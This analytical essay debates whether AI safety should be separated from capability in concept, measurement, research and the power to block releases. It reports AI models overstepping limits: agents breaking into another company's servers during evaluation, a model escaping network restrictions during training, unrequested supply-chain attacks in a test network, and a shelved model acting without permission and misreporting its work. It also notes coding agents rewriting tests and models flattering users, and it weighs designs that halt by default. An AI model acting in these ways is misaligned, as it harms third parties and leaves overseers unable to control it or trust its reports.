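A very capable system should be better at catching its own mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think backtracking and error correction probably explain the improvement. Averaging many answers from o4-mini worked better, with variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But people can't release a drug many times and average the results. They would have to catch the error beforehand, for instance by testing the treatment on a few volunteers, and a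 sensible system might propose that itself.

People may not wait for the test. Redwood Research says that people now limit what AI systems can do and check their output, especially where mistakes would be harmful, but it expects them to run powerful systems autonomously and at massive scale because doing so will be very productive. Each year without a serious error makes the checks look more like a waste of time, and removing them exposes more people to the next serious error.

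## Whether safety should be treated as separate from capability

Someone has to decide when an AI system is good enough to run without human checks. If safety is one part of doing a job well, the engineers who make the system work can decide this with the tests they already use. If safety is separate, the decision may require different tests, different researchers, or an outsider who can overrule the engineers.

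### Four kinds of separation

People who call safety "distinct" may mean any of four things:

- *A separate concept.* A system can be very good at its task and still be unsafe.
- *A separate measurement.* Developers should count safety failures on their own, not fold them into one score for performance.
- *A separate research effort.* Some people should work on preventing safety failures instead of making systems more useful.
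- *A separate power to stop.* Somebody should be able to block a release because it is unsafe, however useful the system is.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. A drug regulator, for example, can block a dangerous drug without researching safer ones.

The claim that safety failures are worse than capability failures supports some ways of separating safety from capability more than others. The conceptual distinction doesn't depend on it, because wrong dosing advice and forced drug trials would still be different kinds of failure if they did equal harm. The case for measuring them separately follows almost directly, since a combined count is misleading if one kind of failure is a thousand times worse than the other. The case for a separate research effort also needs the third premise of the cure-cancer argument, that making a system more capable does not by itself prevent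 safety failures, and some reason to think that nobody would do the work otherwise. Giving someone else the power to stop the developer requires a reason not to leave that decision to the developer, which the claim about severity doesn't provide.

### Reliable and unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, argued in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* that reliability and safety are different properties and that neither guarantees the other. A lift that never leaves the ground floor is safe but unreliable. A system that always does what its designers specified is reliable, but it is unsafe if they specified something dangerous.

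According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents involving modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that missed a hazard or failed to deal with it, and none has come from a failure to check that a system met its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor, and the requirements had not dealt with the danger of that sensor failing. The machine in the cure-cancer story has a similar defect in its objective.

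McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally concentrated on things breaking and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Self-driving vehicles forced engineers to examine the intended function as well.

The main objection to separating safety from capability is that a system that kills its patients has not done what anyone wanted, so we should not call it capable. This is true if we judge success by the intended objective.

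Calling safety a part of competence doesn't remove the need to distinguish a system that kills from one that merely doesn't work. A surgeon whose patients die is a bad surgeon, and so is one who keeps cancelling operations, yet no hospital would record deaths and cancellations as a single number.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of treating AI safety as a special problem. In a 2024 post on X, he wrote that jet travel became safe through decades of careful engineering and gradual refinement, without any magic recipe for safety, and that he expected the same of AI. The comparison is a good one, but it only partly supports his position. Aviation has separate safety requirements and regulators who can ground aircraft. Its engineers also learned a great deal from crashes, which is possible only when early failures are small enough to survive.

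A system can also be unsafe when it does what its user intends, as when it competently provides a pathogen to a terrorist who asks for one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a very capable system aligned with its users' goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because some users want to do harm. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, although in principle some would not.

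### Mistakes and misalignment

Separating safety from capability is most useful if the two kinds of failure need different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the risks from AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work by the remedies they need. It defines *misalignment* as a system knowingly causing harm its developer did not intend, and a *mistake* as a system causing harm without realising it. For example, a system running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The other two groups are misuse and harms that arise from the way many people and systems interact.

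Shah and colleagues then leave mistakes out of the paper because no adversary is trying to get around the safeguards, not because of how much a victim suffers. Ordinary practices such as testing should therefore work about as well as they do for human error, where they have already made severe harm extremely unlikely. Shah and colleagues admit that this is partly because they set a high bar by defining "severe" harm as harm to humanity as a whole.

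The human record may be less reassuring than it seems, because people tend to make different mistakes, whereas ten thousand copies of a model can all make the same one on the same day. Engineers call this a *common mode failure*. If a model is wrong about one drug, it could hurt patients in every hospital that uses it.

The paper lists four remedies for mistakes: making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking each action with a separate safeguard, and releasing systems in stages. Developers have strong commercial reasons to pursue the first, but the other three require them to spend money or lose customers, so competing on capability may not lead them to do all the work needed to prevent mistakes. Checking actions and releasing systems in stages would also help contain a misaligned system. The remedies differ less than the two definitions do, and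 the paper says that its groups overlap.

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, draws the line between safety and capability failures differently. Its example is an armed drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to make sense of what it sees. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and none of the civilians did, and the child was wearing one. The post argues that many familiar blunders are misalignment, like the second case. Language models invent facts because training rewarded lucky guesses and gave nothing for "I don't know". They flatter people because human raters preferred flattery. Coding agents sometimes rewrite a test so that their program passes, even though they are able to leave the test alone.

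This warning is sensible. Someone who sees a system behave stupidly may conclude that it can't do much, when it is actually very capable but pursuing a different goal. For example, a drone that aims well but chooses its targets by their hats is much more dangerous than a drone that can't aim.

A reader objected in the comments that any departure from ideal behaviour, even an ordinary software bug, would then count as misalignment. The reader thought the concept was useful because it identified a new kind of failure, in which a machine acts as though it were hostile. The wide definition also makes separate safety research harder to justify. Users complain about invented facts, so companies already have good reason to reduce them. If invented facts are a typical case of misalignment, companies are already working on misalignment as part of ordinary product development.

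### One score or two

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before the work is done. But it had also become worse at staying within the limits users set. It would carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe, and it reported less reliably on what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

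The press reports give no failure rates, so the figures below are invented. Each model attempts 100 tasks.

| | Finishes within its limits | Oversteps its limits | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 69 | 1 | 30 |
| Newer model | 80 | 5 | 15 |

A company that counts only the tasks finished within limits will prefer the newer model, which finished 80 to the older model's 69. This score counts overstepping as failure, as people who regard safety as part of competence would want. But it counts giving up on a task and completing it by breaking into somebody's server as equally bad.

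Suppose instead that a properly finished task is worth 1, an abandoned task 0, and an overstep −h. The older model scores 69 − h and the newer one 80 − 5h, so the older model is better whenever h is more than 2.75. A single score could include the right value of h, but to calculate that score, someone would have to count the oversteps separately and know how bad they are.

OpenAI later released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, has separate sections for capabilities and safeguards.

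A separate safety score is useful only if it measures something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and the computing power used to train them. Many of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. On a quiz about popular misconceptions, for example, a model that has more general knowledge will make fewer mistakes. A developer could build a larger model, get a higher "safety" score and announce progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

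Higher scores on such a quiz may still be good for users, but they aren't evidence that separate safety work is needed, because they come with ordinary progress in capability. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as the paper points out, since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either.

The models in that study are more than two years old, and results on recent tests of what models do, rather than what they know, seem less closely tied to capability. The UK AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and cheating in the five models it compared. GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than Sol on one test and worse on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target.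 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But in the institute's simulated network, Astra completed more than four times as many unrequested supply-chain attacks as Sol.

Nobody could have predicted both results just from knowing that Astra is the better model. OpenAI designed its test around a failure it already knew about, and companies usually try to fix the failures they know about, so the 0% may be weak evidence about other situations. Measuring safety separately therefore requires several tests, preferably including some that the developer didn't write.

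### The model and the place where it works

Those tests examine a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. McDermid and colleagues call this *upstream* safety and contrast it with *downstream* safety, the older practice of examining a system in a particular setting. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on how hard it can push. In a factory, the people most at risk are the maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

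| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| What people examine | A general model | A system in a particular use |
| How they look for danger | By asking what the model is able to do | By listing hazards in the setting and tracing their causes |
| Main protections | Testing, staged attacks by experts, further training, filters | Backup components, varied designs, very reliable critical parts |

The two fields also have very different ideas of a good result. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million operations. In upstream tests, tricks for getting around a model's refusals sometimes succeed in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues say that this looks very far from acceptable, but that one can't really tell without knowing how people will use the model. For example, the ability to work independently could help a model do harm in many ways or help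 it search for signs of cancer.

The distinction between safety failures and capability failures matters less when we consider their consequences. A syringe pump that delivers ten times the right dose is equally dangerous whichever kind of failure caused it, so a hospital's count of harm should include both.

Downstream analysis also has a gap, because it assumes that a system stays where people put it. A list of the hazards in OpenAI's closed test would not naturally have included Hugging Face's servers. If a system can leave its setting, people have to ask what it could do elsewhere, which is an upstream question.

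### Whether anyone would do the work otherwise

Research is hard to sort into safety work and capability work. Training a language model on human preferences makes it more obedient and also a much better product. A method for spotting errors that people miss can catch a misbehaving model or supply better data for training the next one. Even the intention behind the work doesn't always separate the two. The designer of a chess program wants it to win, so any improvement in its play brings it closer to what the designer intended.

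Defenders of separate research can grant all of this. Their case depends on whether the work would happen anyway, and they argue that the market pays only for the part that users notice. Users may not notice that an assistant finished a task with a password nobody had given it, especially if it leaves this out of its report. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern well, since it improved at what users notice and got worse at what they can easily miss. That may be a coincidence, and OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it cancelled the release.

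The same case is also evidence against the need for separate safety research. OpenAI found the problem itself and gave up a planned launch over it, so commercial incentives must do some good. But this was two months after its agents had broken into another company's servers and made headlines. Companies seem to respond to a type of failure once the public has seen it. The argument for separate research is stronger for failures that haven't happened yet or are too rare to appear in normal testing.

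Rare failures need different methods as well as more effort. For the worst failures, Bloomfield and Rushby mention a target of less than one in a billion hours of operation. Nobody can demonstrate that by running the system and waiting. If a system goes n hours without failing, and the failures are independent and equally likely at any time, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about

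3 / n

To show by testing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They rely instead on safeguards and on understanding how the system works, which more ordinary testing can't replace.

Likewise, an AI model that stays within its limits in all 1,000 test runs may still overstep them in up to 0.3% of similar runs. At a million runs a day, that could mean 3,000 oversteps. Users might be very happy with such a model, and its developer would have little commercial reason to study its internal workings or build an independent check on its behavior.

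This seems to me the best argument for a separate research effort, though it doesn't favour safety failures in particular.

A rare error in dosing advice is as hard to find by testing as a rare break-in, and the same methods might well expose both.

### The power to stop a release

The company that built GPT-6.1 Astra also set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". A company that sets its own standard can also lower it, and the company loses money each time it refuses a release.

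In older industries such as aviation and healthcare, according to McDermid and colleagues, developers do much of the safety analysis and independent reviewers examine it. The reviewers are generally more independent when the product could do more harm. The developer presents a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use. In many sectors, a final independent check of the safety case helps a regulator decide whether to approve the system.

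That arrangement leaves the main decision until deployment, which may be too late for AI. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A regulator who could only forbid releases could not have intervened in either case.

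The asymmetry claim gives some support to a power to stop a release. If a bad release could do enormous and permanent harm, wrongly approving a system may do far more harm than wrongly delaying it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, appeal to the precautionary principle because the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. But delay has downsides too, and the principle doesn't determine how long a delay is worth accepting.

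The better reason for giving this power to an outsider is that most of the people who bear the risk do not profit from it. How much risk to accept is partly a political question, and people do not always answer it consistently. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that a death caused by a self-driving vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver. Engineers and shareholders have no special authority to make such judgements for everyone else.

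The reason for letting a regulator block an unsafe model applies equally to harmful incompetence. It would be strange to let the regulator block a model that breaks into servers but not one that gives fatal medical advice. The power to block a release should depend on how much harm the release might do and whether that harm is reversible. The kind of failure matters only as evidence about those two things.

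### Systems that fail by doing nothing

Designers can also build the ability to stop into the system itself, so that it can refuse individual actions. If the asymmetry claim is right, they should prefer systems that do nothing when they go wrong. Engineers already design some critical equipment to enter a safe state when an error gets worse, and to recover from there.

Bengio and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting on it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. If asked about cancer, it might estimate how likely a drug is to shrink a tumour and help design an experiment to find out whether it does. People would decide whether to run the experiment. The system would have no reason to seize more test subjects, because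 it would have no goal that they could advance.

The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for systems that have goals. Before such a system acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high. It could check its own output the same way and, for instance, withhold a prediction that would improperly influence an election.

But limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If the guardrail allows any action with less than a one in a million chance of serious harm, and the system takes ten million actions a year, up to ten could be expected to do serious harm even if every estimate is right. The estimates may also be wrong. McDermid and colleagues warn that when one AI checks another, both may fail in the same way, unless the second is a different model with different training data. Bengio and colleagues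 expect their design to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution. This is still an argument about a research plan and hasn't been shown in a working system.

The Scientist AI design would do less to prevent harm from incompetence, since the system could still be wrong about a drug. Doing nothing is not always safe either, because a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation does not return the patient to their condition before surgery.

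A model that halted whenever it wasn't sure it had permission would also create a commercial difficulty, because it would finish fewer hard tasks. OpenAI counts it as progress when a model stops giving up on such tasks, and its customers presumably agree. A customer waiting for the work would see many of these halts as laziness, even though a safety engineer would class them as safe failures.
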